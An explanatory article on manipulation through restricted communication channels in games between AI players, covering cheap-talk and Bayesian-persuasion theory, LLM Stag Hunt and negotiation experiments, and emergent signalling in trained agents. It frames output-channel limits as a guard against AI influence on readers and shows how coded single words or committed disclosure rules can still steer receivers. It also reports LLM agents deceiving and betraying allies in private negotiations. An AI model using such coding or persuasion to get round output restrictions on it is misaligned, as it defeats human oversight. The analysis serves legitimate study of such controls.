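# Testing whether a restricted communication channel allows manipulation, using strategy games between AI players

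## What a restricted-communication game is and what it tests

A restricted-communication game is a strategy game whose players can communicate only through a channel the experimenter set up in advance. The channel may allow one word per round, a list of numbers, an offer in a fixed format, or a limited number of free-text messages. Players send what they like within those limits and then choose their moves. The experimenter compares their play with that of groups that had a different channel or none. The players may be people, programs that learn by trial and error, or large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

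Researchers have proposed limiting what an AI system can output to guard against its influence on the people who read it, so it matters how much influence a narrow channel still allows. It also matters because AI agents now negotiate with each other, and someone has to design the channels they use.

### One trial, with the channel open and closed

*Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) gives a small, complete example. Four language models (Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3) play a Stag Hunt, a game named after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all go after it. In each round, every model chooses "Hunt Stag" or "Hunt Hare" without seeing the others' choices. If all four choose stag, each gets 10 points. If even one chooses hare, the stag hunters get 0 and each hare hunter gets 3.

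Each round begins with a message stage, in which every model receives a prompt with the rules, the record of earlier rounds and an instruction to broadcast any single word. The prompt describes this word as non-binding. The model writes its reasoning and then its word, in a fixed format that a program can read. In the action stage, the program sends every player a second prompt with all four words, the payoffs again and a request for a move. This prompt also includes an instruction to consider what the words signal and the question "Is it a trick?" The program then scores the round, records the words and moves, and starts the next one. If all four players hunt stag in all three rounds, each finishes with 30 points.

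When the channel is closed, the payoffs stay the same, but each model gets only one prompt per round and sees no words from the other players. The mixed groups chose stag 0% of the time with the channel closed and 96.7% of the time with the one-word channel open.

The two versions differ in more than the channel, though. The silent version's prompt gives the game length as 10 rounds, while the paper's rules give three and the talking version's prompts give no number. The message prompt also instructs each model to find a message that will "help you coordinate with others", and some of the gap could come from this advice, which the silent players never see. A cleaner comparison would use the same prompts in both versions and not deliver the messages in the silent one.

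### How a message changes play when the payoffs stay put

Sending a message does not itself change any player's points. Economists call such messages cheap talk, which Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, describe as costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable messages that may affect what the listener believes. They argue that talk affects payoffs indirectly, because people respond to it and their responses change the payoffs.

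In the Stag Hunt, a player's best choice depends only on p, the probability they assign to all three other players hunting stag. Hunting stag earns 10p points on average, while hunting hare earns 3 points whatever the others do, so stag is the better choice when p is above 0.3.

That looks like a low bar, but three things have to go right at once. If the others choose independently and each joins with probability q, then p = q³, and q has to exceed the cube root of 0.3, about 0.67. A player who thinks each of the others 60% likely to join puts the chance of a full hunt at about 0.22, expects 2.2 points from stag, and takes the hare. Suppose the broadcast words raise that 60% to 80%. The chance of a full hunt becomes 0.51, stag is now worth 5.1 points, and the same player switches. (Independence does a lot of work in this sum. If the three others are copies of one model and certain to decide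 alike, then p = q and 30% is enough.)

All four players hunting stag and all four hunting hare are both Nash equilibria, outcomes in which nobody gains by switching alone. Talk can help the group settle on the better one. If the others believe an announcement of "stag", the announcer has a reason to carry it out, and Farrell and Rabin call such a message self-committing. They call a message self-signalling if the sender wants it believed only when it is true. "Stag" is not self-signalling in their two-player version, because a rabbit hunter gets 8 points if the other player hunts stag and 7 if both hunt rabbits, so she wants the other to believe "stag" whatever she plans to do. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued that the message is therefore not credible and that talk achieves nothing in this game. Farrell and Rabin took this argument seriously but suspected that talk would still help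 considerably.

In Madmoun and Lahlou's Stag Hunt, hunting hare earns 3 points regardless of what the others do. A model that says "stag" and then hunts hare therefore gains nothing from the lie within the round, although each player it fools loses 3 points. With these payoffs, the game is a fair test of whether a word can coordinate a group but a poor test of manipulation, because a player who cares only about its own points has no motive to lie.

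In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the version that Madmoun and Lahlou use elsewhere in their study, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose one player promises to cooperate. If the promise is true, the other player gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If it is false, the other player gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is better in both cases. A message can change only the receiver's beliefs about the sender, so it gives a self-interested receiver no reason to cooperate. The sender still has an incentive to try, because persuading a would-be defector to cooperate and then defecting raises the sender's payoff from 1 to 5 and lowers the receiver's from 1 to 0.

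Language models seem to follow this pattern, at least roughly. In *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026), where players exchange only numbers, communication had a weaker effect in the Prisoner's Dilemma than in the Stag Hunt. The argument assumes a single round and a player who cares only about points. In repeated games, keeping a promise can benefit a player in later rounds, and people often cooperate with someone who has promised to cooperate even when defecting would earn them more points.

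### Ways to restrict a channel

Experimenters can limit the set of permitted symbols. In *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* (Duffy and Feltovich, 2000), human players sent one of two labels, each naming a move. Experimenters can also limit message length. A one-word limit, for example, leaves the vocabulary open but rules out explanations and conditions such as "I will if you will". A third option is to fix the grammar. An offer form with blanks for who gives what can hold a long, intricate proposal but has no place for a threat or an excuse.

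The number of messages players can exchange is a separate setting. O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperate to Compete*, built a conquest game modelled on the board game Risk, in which language models bargain in free text. A player may open only one negotiation per turn, of at most eight messages. This lets the players haggle, which they could not do if each sent a single word at the same time.

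Games also differ in who sees each message. In the four-player Stag Hunt, everyone hears every word, so no player can tell two partners different things. The negotiations in the conquest game are private, and O'Neill and colleagues describe a match in which one player allied with two rivals and then persuaded one of them to attack the other. It also matters whether one player or both can send messages. Duffy and Feltovich picked one member of each pair at random to send the message, so the two players could not make conflicting announcements.

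Whether promises are binding depends partly on the channel and partly on the game's rules. In the conquest game, no rule enforces a deal, and the only penalty for betrayal is how the other players react. A promise that the rules enforce is no longer cheap talk, because it limits the moves a player can make. If two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma could sign such a promise, they could easily escape the dilemma by committing to cooperate.

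An experimenter also has to decide which players to cut off from the channel. Madmoun and Lahlou closed it for everybody. O'Neill and colleagues barred one agent from negotiating while its rivals went on talking, and its win rate fell from 22.2% to 12.3%. The drop measures how much access helps a player whose rivals have it. Since only one player can win, somebody else gained from the agent's silence, but we can't tell from its win rate alone whether its would-be partners did.

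### Three senses of expressiveness

Calling one channel more expressive than another can mean any of three things. One is that it has a higher capacity, which is the most information a channel can carry per use. If a sender can choose among N distinct messages, the capacity is log₂ N bits, which is 1 bit for a choice of two labels, about 15.6 bits for one word from a vocabulary of 50,000, and about 33 bits for ten digits. Ten digits therefore have a higher capacity than one word, but capacity doesn't account for meaning, which a word already has and a string of digits usually does not.

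Actual use is how far the messages depend on what the sender knows or plans, and effect is how the messages change play. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) drew this distinction using the terms positive signalling, when messages depend on the sender's observations or actions, and positive listening, when the receiver's behaviour depends on the messages. They trained pairs of learning agents on simple games with a message channel, and found agents whose messages predicted their own next moves but had no influence on the other player. Someone who studied only the messages would have thought the agents were communicating.

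A channel can also affect play when its messages carry no measurable information about the sender's move. Suppose four models broadcast "stag" and hunt stag in every round. The word never varies, so a statistical measure of how much it reveals about the sender's move is zero. Without the channel, however, the group may fall back on hunting hares, because each receiver was responding to the ordinary meaning of the word and had no way of knowing that its partners would have said it regardless. An experimenter who wants to know what a channel does therefore needs to compare play with and without it, as well as measure information. Even that comparison doesn't show whether the content of the message mattered or whether any text in its place would have had the same effect. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) examines this question for repeated games.

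### Coordination, persuasion and manipulation

A channel can have a large effect and still be good for everyone. Each player's average payoff with the channel open, minus their average with it closed, separates the benign uses from the others. This difference is Δ_S for the sender and Δ_R for the receiver.

- Coordination is the use of messages to reach an outcome that is better for both, so Δ_S and Δ_R are both positive.
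- Persuasion is a change in the receiver's choice, brought about by messages, in the direction that the sender wants. It puts no condition on Δ_R.
- Manipulation is persuasion with a negative Δ_R: the receiver would have done better with no channel.

Suppose four Stag Hunt players all hunt hare when the channel is closed, and score 3 points each. If they all say "stag" and hunt it when the channel is open, they have coordinated, and each gains 7 points over the closed-channel game. If one player says "stag" but hunts hare, the other three drop from 3 to 0 while the liar stays at 3. That counts as manipulation if the liar wanted the others to hunt stag, as it might if it cared about finishing ahead. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a successful false promise gives Δ_S = +4 and Δ_R = −1.

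No player goes through the same round twice, so in practice we compare average scores with the channel open and closed, and the channel can harm some players even when the average rises. For example, Duffy and Feltovich had human players play a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player got 70 points if both cooperated and 40 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 80 and the cooperator got 10. The reported frequencies imply that players averaged about 43 points with the channel closed, and that senders and receivers both averaged about 47 with it open, so by the definitions above the channel produced coordination. Yet nearly half of the senders who announced cooperation then defected. A receiver who trusted one of them got 10 points, but with the channel closed would most likely have defected and got at least 40.

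A message can be compared with silence or, as Sobel (2019) does in *Lying and Deception in Games*, with the other messages the sender could have sent. Sobel defines a lie as a statement the speaker believes to be false, and deception as inducing beliefs further from the truth than another available message would have. A message is damaging if the sender had another action available that would have led the receiver to a better decision, and a bluff is a deception that benefits the sender. Suppose an adviser knows that three options are worth 10, 6 and 0 to a client, and recommends the second because it pays the adviser a commission. The client would average 5.3 by choosing blindly, so the advice is better than silence and doesn't count as manipulation by that baseline. It is damaging by Sobel's test, because an honest recommendation would have led the client to the option worth 10. Silence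 seems the right baseline for deciding whether to open a channel at all, but Sobel's is better for judging the sender's conduct.

A definition based on payoffs also misses false beliefs that don't lower the player's payoff. A Stag Hunt player who distrusts one partner and has settled on hare may still believe another partner's false message of "stag". The player gets 3 points either way, so the scores don't reveal the deception. To detect it, the experimenter has to ask players what they believe or compare what senders said with what they planned.

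The payoff table also leaves out harm to people outside the game. Farrell and Rabin consider two competing firms, one of which tells the other, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." If both keep to it, both earn more, and the exchange counts as coordination under the definition, even though customers pay a higher price.

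## What game theory says a limited channel can do

Economists mostly study communication in games with one sender, who knows some fact, and one receiver, who has to act without knowing it. The sender may fail to convey the fact because the receiver has reason to distrust anything he says about it, or because the channel can't carry enough information. Economists have worked out both limits in some detail, and the limit set by distrust is often much tighter.

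### Cheap talk from a biased sender

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, built the standard model of cheap talk between an expert and a decision-maker. For example, a department knows what budget it needs, and a finance office sets the budget without knowing the need. The need, θ, is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. If the office sets the budget at a, it loses (θ − a)², so it wants to match the need exactly. The department loses (θ + b − a)², so it always wants b more than it needs. Both sides know b, which is the bias of the sender (here, the department).

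If the office believed every figure it heard, the department would report θ + b and get exactly what it wanted. An office that saw this coming would subtract b, the department would add more to make up for it, and soon no exact figure would mean anything. Vaguer messages can survive. Crawford and Sobel showed that in every equilibrium the sender in effect cuts the range of possible states into intervals and reveals only which interval the true state lies in. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found incorrect statements in the original proof and supplied a sound one. The theorem itself stands.)

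The cuts must be placed so that the department has no reason to misreport its need. The office answers each message with the midpoint of its interval, which is the best guess it can make. A department whose need lies exactly on a cut must like the budgets from the messages below and above equally well, or departments close to the cut would send the wrong message. The department wants its need plus b, so the cut plus b must lie halfway between the two midpoints. This makes each interval 4b longer than the one below it. High messages are vaguer because the department is always tempted to claim a little more than the truth, and it holds back only if the next message up would bring a budget larger than it wants.

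The extra lengths add up to 2N(N − 1)b for N intervals, and they have to fit inside a range of length 1. So N distinct messages are possible only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1.

If b = 1/20, each interval must be 0.2 longer than the one below it. With three intervals, these extra lengths add up to 0.6 of the range. The remaining 0.4 is split equally, so the intervals have lengths 2/15, 5/15 and 8/15, with cuts at 2/15 and 7/15. A department whose need is exactly 7/15 (about 0.467) wants 0.517, which is halfway between the 0.300 it would get by sending the middle message and the 0.733 it would get by sending the top one. The department can use at most three messages, because with four intervals the extra lengths alone would add up to 1.2, more than the whole range.

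| Distinct messages | Cuts when b = 1/20 | Office's average loss, b = 1/20 | Office's average loss, no bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no information) | none | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 2/5 | 0.023 | 0.021 |
| 3 | 2/15 and 7/15 | 0.016 | 0.009 |
| 4 | not possible | – | 0.005 |

The last column shows a department that wants exactly what the office wants and divides the range evenly. The bias hardly matters with two messages, but with three the office loses nearly half of the accuracy it could have had, because the top interval covers more than half of the range.

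A choice among the three messages carries about 1.4 bits, while one word from a vocabulary of 50,000 can carry 15.6. This department has no use for the extra capacity, and longer messages or a larger vocabulary would not change that. All 50,000 words could have distinct meanings only if the bias b were below about two ten-billionths. A two-label channel does restrict this department, which would use a third label if it had one, but the third would lower the office's loss by only 0.007. If b is 1/4 or more, the office learns nothing over any channel.

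Both sides gain from the communication that is possible. The department's average loss is always b² more than the office's, so going from silence to three messages lowers each loss by about 0.067. This counts as coordination as defined above. Crawford and Sobel also found, under some further assumptions, that both sides do best on average in the equilibrium with the most intervals, and that the office does better the closer the two sides' interests are. However, the players are not guaranteed to reach that equilibrium. If the office ignores every message, the department has no reason to make its messages informative, and if the messages are uninformative, the office is right to ignore them. Game theorists call this babbling, and it is an equilibrium at every level of bias.

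### An unreliable channel can help

A less reliable channel can sometimes convey more information, because much of what limits communication is distrust. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) recounts an early example from the game theorist Roger Myerson, in which the sender has a carrier pigeon that gets through half the time. The sender releases it in only one of two possible states. If the pigeon arrives, the receiver knows the state; otherwise, the receiver can't tell whether it got lost or was never sent. Both players do better than they would with a reliable messenger, who in this game could not tell the receiver anything credible.

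Blume and colleagues added noise to Crawford and Sobel's model. With a small probability, the office receives a random message instead of the one the department sent, and it can't tell when this happens. In their example, b = 1/10. Without noise, the department can use two messages, with a cut at 0.3, and the office's average loss is 37/1200. With an error rate of 1/126, there is an equilibrium that uses three messages, with cuts at 0.04 and 0.32, and the average loss falls to 36/1200.

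When its need is in the middle or top interval, the department always sends the one message reserved for that interval. When its need is in the bottom interval, it picks at random from all the other messages. A random error will almost surely look like a message from the bottom interval, so when the office receives one of these, there is about a one in six chance that it is an error and the true need could be anything. The office therefore sets a budget of 0.10, although the average need in that interval is 0.02. Departments with very small needs are willing to reveal them because the office's caution gives them a larger budget.

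The finer intervals alone would lower the office's loss by 0.0028. Errors offset 0.0004 of that reduction, and hedging against errors the office cannot detect offsets another 0.0015, leaving a net gain of about 3% of the original loss. Blume and colleagues proved that a small enough amount of noise helps both sides at any bias below 1/2, except at certain exact values (1/8, 1/18, 1/32 and so on). For biases between 1/4 and 1/2, such noise makes communication possible where a perfect channel allows none.

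Two strangers, or two language models, seem unlikely to hit on such a code unprompted, so the practical importance of the result is doubtful. But it does show that corrupting some of the messages does not necessarily reduce what the players can tell each other.

### A sender who commits to a rule

In cheap talk, the sender is free to lie. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) analyzes how much a sender could gain by committing to a disclosure rule before learning the state. The rule sets the probability of each message in each state. The receiver knows the rule, and the sender must truthfully report the message it produces. "Bayesian" refers to the receiver, who updates her beliefs by Bayes's rule, the formula for how far evidence should shift a probability.

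In their example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whatever the truth, and a judge wants to be right. Both initially believe there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty. The judge convicts if she thinks guilt is at least as likely as innocence, so with no evidence she always acquits. The prosecutor chooses what investigation to run and must by law report the full result. An investigation that always found the truth would lead to convictions in 30% of cases.

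The prosecutor can double that conviction rate. His best investigation always returns "guilty" for a guilty defendant and returns "guilty" for an innocent one with probability 3/7. The judge then hears "guilty" in 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60% of cases. Half of those defendants are guilty, which is just enough for her to convict. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants when only 30% are guilty, even though she knows how and why the prosecutor designed the investigation this way.

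Bayes's rule allows this because it constrains only the average of the judge's beliefs. Across all the messages she might hear, her probability of guilt must average the 30% she started with, and it does, since 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Because that average is fixed, the prosecutor gets the most convictions by never making her surer of guilt than she needs to be to convict.

The size of the channel matters little in this model. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that the sender can always do as well by recommending an action as with any richer set of messages. The sender therefore never needs more messages than the receiver has actions. If a receiver of this kind faces a single choice between two moves, a one-bit channel serves the sender as well as free text. When free text moves real receivers further than a single word, the extra effect must come from something outside this model, such as an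 argument they had not thought of, or a mistake.

The prosecutor's influence depends on the commitment. If he could look at the evidence and then say whatever he liked, he would say "guilty" every time, and the judge would learn nothing and acquit. Kamenica and Gentzkow list settings where commitment is realistic, such as clinical trials that must be registered in advance and schools with a fixed grading policy. The players in Madmoun and Lahlou's Stag Hunt have no such commitment. The model still gives an upper limit on what senders without commitment can gain by talking to a receiver who reasons correctly, because Kamenica and Gentzkow also proved that the sender gains at least as much in it as in any other communication game between the same two parties.

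### When the channel is too small for the rule

One bit is enough for one two-way decision, but a sender may have many decisions to influence and only a few messages. *Persuasion with limited communication capacity* (Le Treust and Tomala, 2019) studies this case by combining Kamenica and Gentzkow's model with information theory, the mathematics of how much information a channel can carry.

A firm wants investors to approve as many of its projects as possible. Each project is equally likely to be good or bad. An approved project earns the investors 1 if it is good and loses them 7 if it is bad, and a rejected project earns them nothing. If a project is good with probability p, the investors expect to earn p − 7(1 − p) by approving it, which is negative when p is below 7/8. Without any information about a project, p is 1/2, so they reject every project.

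Suppose first that the firm can send one two-way message, "good" or "bad", about each project. Its best rule is to say "good" about every good project and about one in seven of the bad ones. The investors hear "good" with probability 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/7 = 4/7. The chance that such a project really is good is (1/2)/(4/7) = 7/8, so they approve it, and the firm gets 4/7 of its projects through. (At exactly 7/8 the investors don't mind either way. The firm can tip them over by calling slightly fewer bad projects good, at almost no cost to itself.)

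Suppose the investors allow the firm only half as many messages as it has projects. If the firm picks half of its projects and handles each of them as before, the investors approve 4/7 of that half and reject the rest, so they approve 2/7 of all projects, or about 0.286.

The firm does better by pairing its projects and sending one message for each pair. It always says "good" if both projects are good, says it with probability 1/6 if exactly one is good, and never says it if both are bad. The investors then hear "good" with probability 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/6 = 1/3. Given that message, both projects are good with probability 6/8, and each is the only good one with probability 1/8. Each project is therefore good with probability 7/8, so the investors approve both. The firm gets 1/3 of its projects through with the same number of messages.

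Larger batches work better still, up to a limit that Le Treust and Tomala calculate from the channel's capacity. They measure the investors' uncertainty about a project by its entropy, H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 bit when good and bad are equally likely and 0 when the investors are certain. Half a two-way message per project can remove at most half a bit of uncertainty per project, so on average half a bit has to remain. Let λ be the share of projects that the investors approve, at a belief of 7/8, and let p be their belief about the ones they reject. Then

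1/2 = λ × 7/8 + (1 − λ) × p

1/2 = λ × H(7/8) + (1 − λ) × H(p).

The first equation requires the investors' average belief after the messages to equal their belief before them, and the second requires the firm to use the channel's full capacity. The solution is λ ≈ 0.519 and p ≈ 0.095. The firm can never do better than this, but it can get as close as it likes by using large enough batches.

So halving the number of messages reduces the firm's approvals by only about 9%, if the firm codes the messages well. One reason is that persuading takes less capacity than informing. The investors need a full bit per project to learn the truth about each one, but the firm's best rule with unlimited messages conveys only about 0.69 bits per project, because it deliberately leaves them in some doubt about every project they approve. In the long run, cutting the capacity from 1 bit per project to 0.69 would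 stop an honest adviser from reporting everything without reducing the approvals a self-interested one could win.

The general theorem has the same form. If the sender uses a channel of capacity C k times to influence n similar decisions, his average payoff can't exceed the best he could get from a rule that passes kC/n bits per decision, and it approaches that bound as k and n grow. If k and C stay fixed while n grows, his average payoff ends up hardly higher than if he had stayed silent.

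Noise is another way of lowering capacity here. If the channel flips a two-way message a quarter of the time, a single message can never raise the investors' belief above 3/4, so they approve nothing. Over a long series of projects with one such message each, the firm can get the share up to about 0.298 by building redundancy into the whole series. Noise can't help this firm as it helped the department, because a sender who can commit to a rule can already include any useful randomness in it.

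These bounds offer little reassurance about a one-word channel. Recommending approval or rejection for each of 15 projects requires 2¹⁵ = 32,768 distinct messages, and a 50,000-word vocabulary has enough words to cover them. A firm that had agreed a code with its investors could therefore make all 15 recommendations with a single word and get the full 4/7 of the projects approved. This assumes that they share a code, that the firm knows about all 15 projects before choosing the word, and that it commits to the rule. Without the code, the investors can rely only on the word's ordinary meaning.

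### Counting messages instead of bits

Batching does not help a sender who has only one decision to influence. His influence then depends on how many different messages he has compared with the number of things he might want to recommend. Aybas and Turkel (2026) worked out how much a committed sender loses when he has only k messages for a single decision in *Persuasion with Coarse Communication*. Their examples are credit ratings, hygiene scores and banks' internal grades for borrowers, all of which reduce a complicated assessment to one of a few fixed values.

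Suppose the sender's payoff is measured from zero, where zero is the worst that any belief of the receiver's could bring him. Going from k messages to k + 1 can then raise his payoff by at most 2/(k − 1) times what he already gets with k. A third message could at most triple his payoff, and an eleventh could add at most about 22%. The proof takes the best rule with k + 1 messages and merges two of the messages. The sender loses at most the payoff from those two, so if he chooses the pair well he keeps at least a share (k − 1)/(k + 1) of the total.

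Chaining these steps together compares a sender limited to two messages with one who can use as many as they want. If n is the number of states or the number of actions, whichever is smaller, two messages secure at least 2/(n(n − 1)) of the payoff available with unlimited messages. That is the full payoff for n = 2, a third of it for n = 3, and only 1/45 for n = 10. A guarantee that weak is little help in predicting the payoff in a particular game, and two messages may do much better in practice.

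Aybas and Turkel give an example in which the sender's payoff is (k − 1)/8 with k messages, for k up to seven, and 1 with eight. A shop with ten products fits these numbers. Each product is equally likely to be the one that suits the customer, and she buys a product only if she is at least 80% sure it suits her. The shop doesn't care which one she buys. With two messages, it can say "buy product 1" or "nothing for you today". It recommends product 1 whenever that is the right one, which happens 10% of the time, and in as many other cases as it can without lowering her confidence below 80%. It therefore sells to 0.10/0.80, or 1/8, of all customers.

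Each further message lets the shop recommend one more product and sell to another eighth of its customers, so with seven messages it sells to 6/8 of them. The eighth message adds the remaining 2/8. The shop's eight recommended products are now together the right choice for 80% of customers, so it can spread the other 20% over the eight recommendations and never has to say "nothing for you today". More messages don't help the shop, although the customer could still learn more from them.

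An experimenter who widens a channel step by step might therefore see steady gains, then a jump, then no further gain. In a game with two moves, the whole effect should appear once the channel allows a second message. The number of moves matters as much to the design as the number of permitted words, because experimenters can't measure the value of a richer channel in a game with few moves.

### Why a lone receiver who updates correctly doesn't lose

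So far the sender has done very well out of these channels. The prosecutor doubles his convictions, and the firm gets most of its projects approved. But the judge and the investors are no worse off for listening, and the reason is quite general.

Let a₀ be the action that the receiver would take without a channel. She can still take a₀ after hearing any message, so whatever action she chooses must be worth at least as much to her as a₀, given what she then believes. Averaged over all messages, her choices are therefore worth at least as much as always taking a₀, which would give her the same average value as having no channel. In the notation used earlier, Δ_R can't be negative.

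The investors are exactly at this boundary. Of every eight projects they approve, seven earn them 1 each and one loses them 7, so they gain nothing overall, just as if they had rejected every project. The judge is right 70% of the time whether or not she hears from the prosecutor. In both cases the sender gets all the benefit of the channel. The finance office shares in the benefit because its interests largely overlap with the department's. These results are averages, and an investor who funds a bad project still loses 7 on it.

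A fully honest rule would have earned the investors half a point per project, so the firm's rule is damaging by Sobel's test, even though it isn't manipulation.

The argument assumes that the receiver knows what rule the sender is following, or at least has accurate expectations about it. Kamenica (2019), reviewing this literature, describes its receivers as people who understand how the information came about and respond to it rationally. Without these conditions, the receiver is no longer protected. Suppose the firm has made no commitment and calls every project good, and the investors believe it. They approve every project and lose 3 points per project on average, while the firm's approval rate rises from 0 to 100%. The firm has manipulated them, and its approval rate is above 4/7, the most it could get from investors who update correctly. An experimenter who saw an approval rate well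 above 4/7 in this game would know that the investors were making mistakes, even without asking them what they believed.

Mistakes don't always hurt the person who makes them. A finance office that believed every figure from a department with a bias of 1/20 would overpay by 1/20 and lose at most 0.0025. It loses far more, 0.016, in the best equilibrium, where the office is suspicious and the department is vague. Trust does hurt the office when its interests are far from the department's. With a bias of 1/2, the office would lose about 0.167 on average by believing every figure, twice what it would lose with no communication. Experiments are needed to find out whether language models and people make the harmful kind of mistake.

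Information from another source can also affect what the sender is willing to say. Moreno de Barreda (2010), in *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, gave the receiver in Crawford and Sobel's model some evidence of her own and found that this can make the sender's messages less informative. The argument above still holds for the message, since the receiver can ignore it, but a better-informed receiver doesn't necessarily get more informative messages.

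A receiver who makes no mistakes can still lose if another player also has a move. In the budget and project examples, the fact in question is the same whether or not the sender speaks. In a strategy game, the receiver often wants to know what the sender is about to do, and opening the channel may change what the sender does.

In the game of Chicken, for example, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Each gets 3 if both swerve and 0 if both go straight. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. Suppose that without communication, neither driver knows what to expect, and they play the equilibrium in which each swerves with probability 1/2. Each then gets 2 on average. Now suppose one driver can send one word, and she says "straight". If the other driver believes her, his best reply is to swerve, and if he swerves, her best move is to go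 straight, as she said. In that equilibrium she gets 4 and he gets 1.

The receiver understood the message correctly and made the best possible reply, and ignoring it would have earned him only 0. But Δ_S is +2 and Δ_R is −1, so the sender's one-bit message counts as manipulation even though it was true.

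## Agents that learn their own signals

The players in these models already agree on what each message means, or can work it out. In other research, they start with no agreement. Researchers connect untrained neural networks by a channel of arbitrary symbols and train them by reinforcement learning, which makes choices that earn a high reward more frequent. The symbols have no effect on the score by themselves, so, as *Mimicry and the Emergence of Cooperative Communication* (2024) explains, they acquire meaning only because using them raises the reward. A sender in such an experiment can exploit a receiver only through a code that the receiver has learned to follow, not through persuasive language or a habit of trust.

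### How a symbol gets its meaning

The simplest setting is the signalling game, which goes back to the philosopher David Lewis. In the version that *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication* (2024) describes, a sender sees an object and a receiver has to pick it out from several candidates. Suppose there are two objects, red and blue, and two symbols, 0 and 1. One pass through a typical training loop then has five steps:

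1. The program draws an object at random and shows it to the sender only.
2. The sender's network gives each symbol a probability, and the program draws one symbol accordingly.
3. The receiver's network takes in the symbol and gives each object a probability, and the program draws the receiver's pick.
4. Both agents get a reward of 1 if the pick is right and 0 if it is wrong.
5. The program adjusts both networks. It moves each network's parameters in proportion to (r − V) × ∇log π, where r is the reward, V is the reward expected beforehand, and ∇log π is the direction that makes the agent's latest choice more likely. A choice that did better than expected becomes more frequent, and one that did worse becomes rarer.

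The program repeats this many thousands of times. Suppose the untrained sender happens to send 1 for 55% of red objects and 45% of blue ones. A receiver that picks red on seeing 1 is right 55% of the time, so training makes it slightly more likely to pick red after a 1. Once the receiver picks red 60% of the time after a 1 and 40% of the time after a 0, a sender looking at the red object earns more by sending 1, so training makes it send 1 for red slightly more often. Each adjustment strengthens the other until 1 means red. If the untrained sender had happened to send 1 more often for blue, 1 would have come to mean blue.

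When the agents' interests differ, the program adjusts each agent's network according to that agent's own reward. A sender that loses when the receiver understands a symbol will learn to stop using it to convey information, and a receiver that loses by following a symbol will learn to ignore it.

### Selfish and prosocial bargainers

Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, trained two agents to divide a pool of up to five each of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent had its own private value for each kind, from 0 to 10 points per item. The agents took turns either accepting the other's last proposal, which ended the game, or making a new one. If they ran out of turns, both got nothing. The limit varied at random between 4 and 10 turns, because with a fixed limit one agent learned to wait for the final turn and make a lopsided offer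 that the other had to accept.

The agents had two channels. The proposal channel showed the other agent the exact division on offer, and a proposal was binding once accepted. The linguistic channel carried non-binding messages made of arbitrary symbols. Cao and colleagues opened one channel, both or neither. With the proposal channel closed, the agents still made proposals, but each had to accept or reject the other's proposal without seeing it. Selfish agents earned only their own points, while prosocial agents earned the sum of both agents' points.

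The table gives the average share of the highest possible joint score that each kind of pair achieved, over 20 training runs.

| Open channels | Selfish pairs | Prosocial pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Symbols only | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Proposals only | 0.81 to 0.95 (middle half of results) | 0.93 |
| Both | 0.87 | 0.92 |

Visible proposals helped the selfish agents. In one recorded game, the last proposal gave one agent 37 points and the other 35, out of a possible joint total of 77. The symbols did not help them. They mostly repeated one symbol, and one agent or the other took the whole pool. This explains their scores, because an item is worth 5 points on average to any one agent and about 6.8 to the one that values it more, so giving everything to one agent yields roughly 73% of the maximum joint score.

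Prosocial agents did learn a code. Cao and colleagues trained a separate program to guess the agents' private values from the messages. It guessed 81% of the second agent's values correctly, against 20% by chance, but only 26% of the first agent's, because the second agent had become the speaker and the first the listener. The symbols raised the joint score only from 0.95 to 0.99. The score had little room to rise, because an agent that keeps whatever it values above 5 and gives away the rest gets about 93% of the maximum without any messages.

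Cao and colleagues thought the selfish agents' failure supported the view that language needs cooperation to emerge, and that it agreed with Crawford and Sobel. That goes further than the theory, which allows partial communication when the conflict of interest is moderate. The rules of the game suggest a simpler explanation. If the other agent can't see a proposal before accepting it, a selfish agent has no reason to ask for less than everything, whatever messages the two exchange. The comparison between channels also changes two things at once, because the proposals were binding and had a built-in meaning. Selfish agents might have succeeded with either feature alone.

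In a further experiment, Cao and colleagues trained one selfish agent with a community of ten partners, some of them prosocial, and then scored it against the prosocial ones. When the agents had no name tags, the selfish agent got 76% to 88% of its own maximum with only the proposal channel open, and 97% to 100% with only the symbol channel open. It probably did better with symbols because its partners could no longer see how greedy its proposals were, and apparently not because its messages manipulated them. The only community that used the symbols to convey information was built around a prosocial agent.

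### Turning up the conflict of interest

Noukhovitch and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Communication under Competition*, studied the range between selfish and prosocial agents with a game played on a circle. The sender sees its own target, a random point on the circle. The receiver's target lies a fixed angle b further round, but the receiver sees neither target. It picks a point after getting the sender's message, and each agent loses the number of degrees between that point and its own target. The agents' interests are identical at b = 0° and opposed at b = 180°.

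Without messages, each agent loses 90° on average, since the pick is equally likely to be anything from 0° to 180° away from its target. If the sender reveals its target exactly, the receiver goes to its own target and loses nothing, while the sender loses b. Complete honesty is therefore better for the sender than silence if b is below 90°. Above 90°, the sender does better by staying silent, although each agent would lose only b/2 if the pick were halfway between the targets. When b is 180°, the two losses always add up to 180°, so any gain for one agent is an equal loss for the other.

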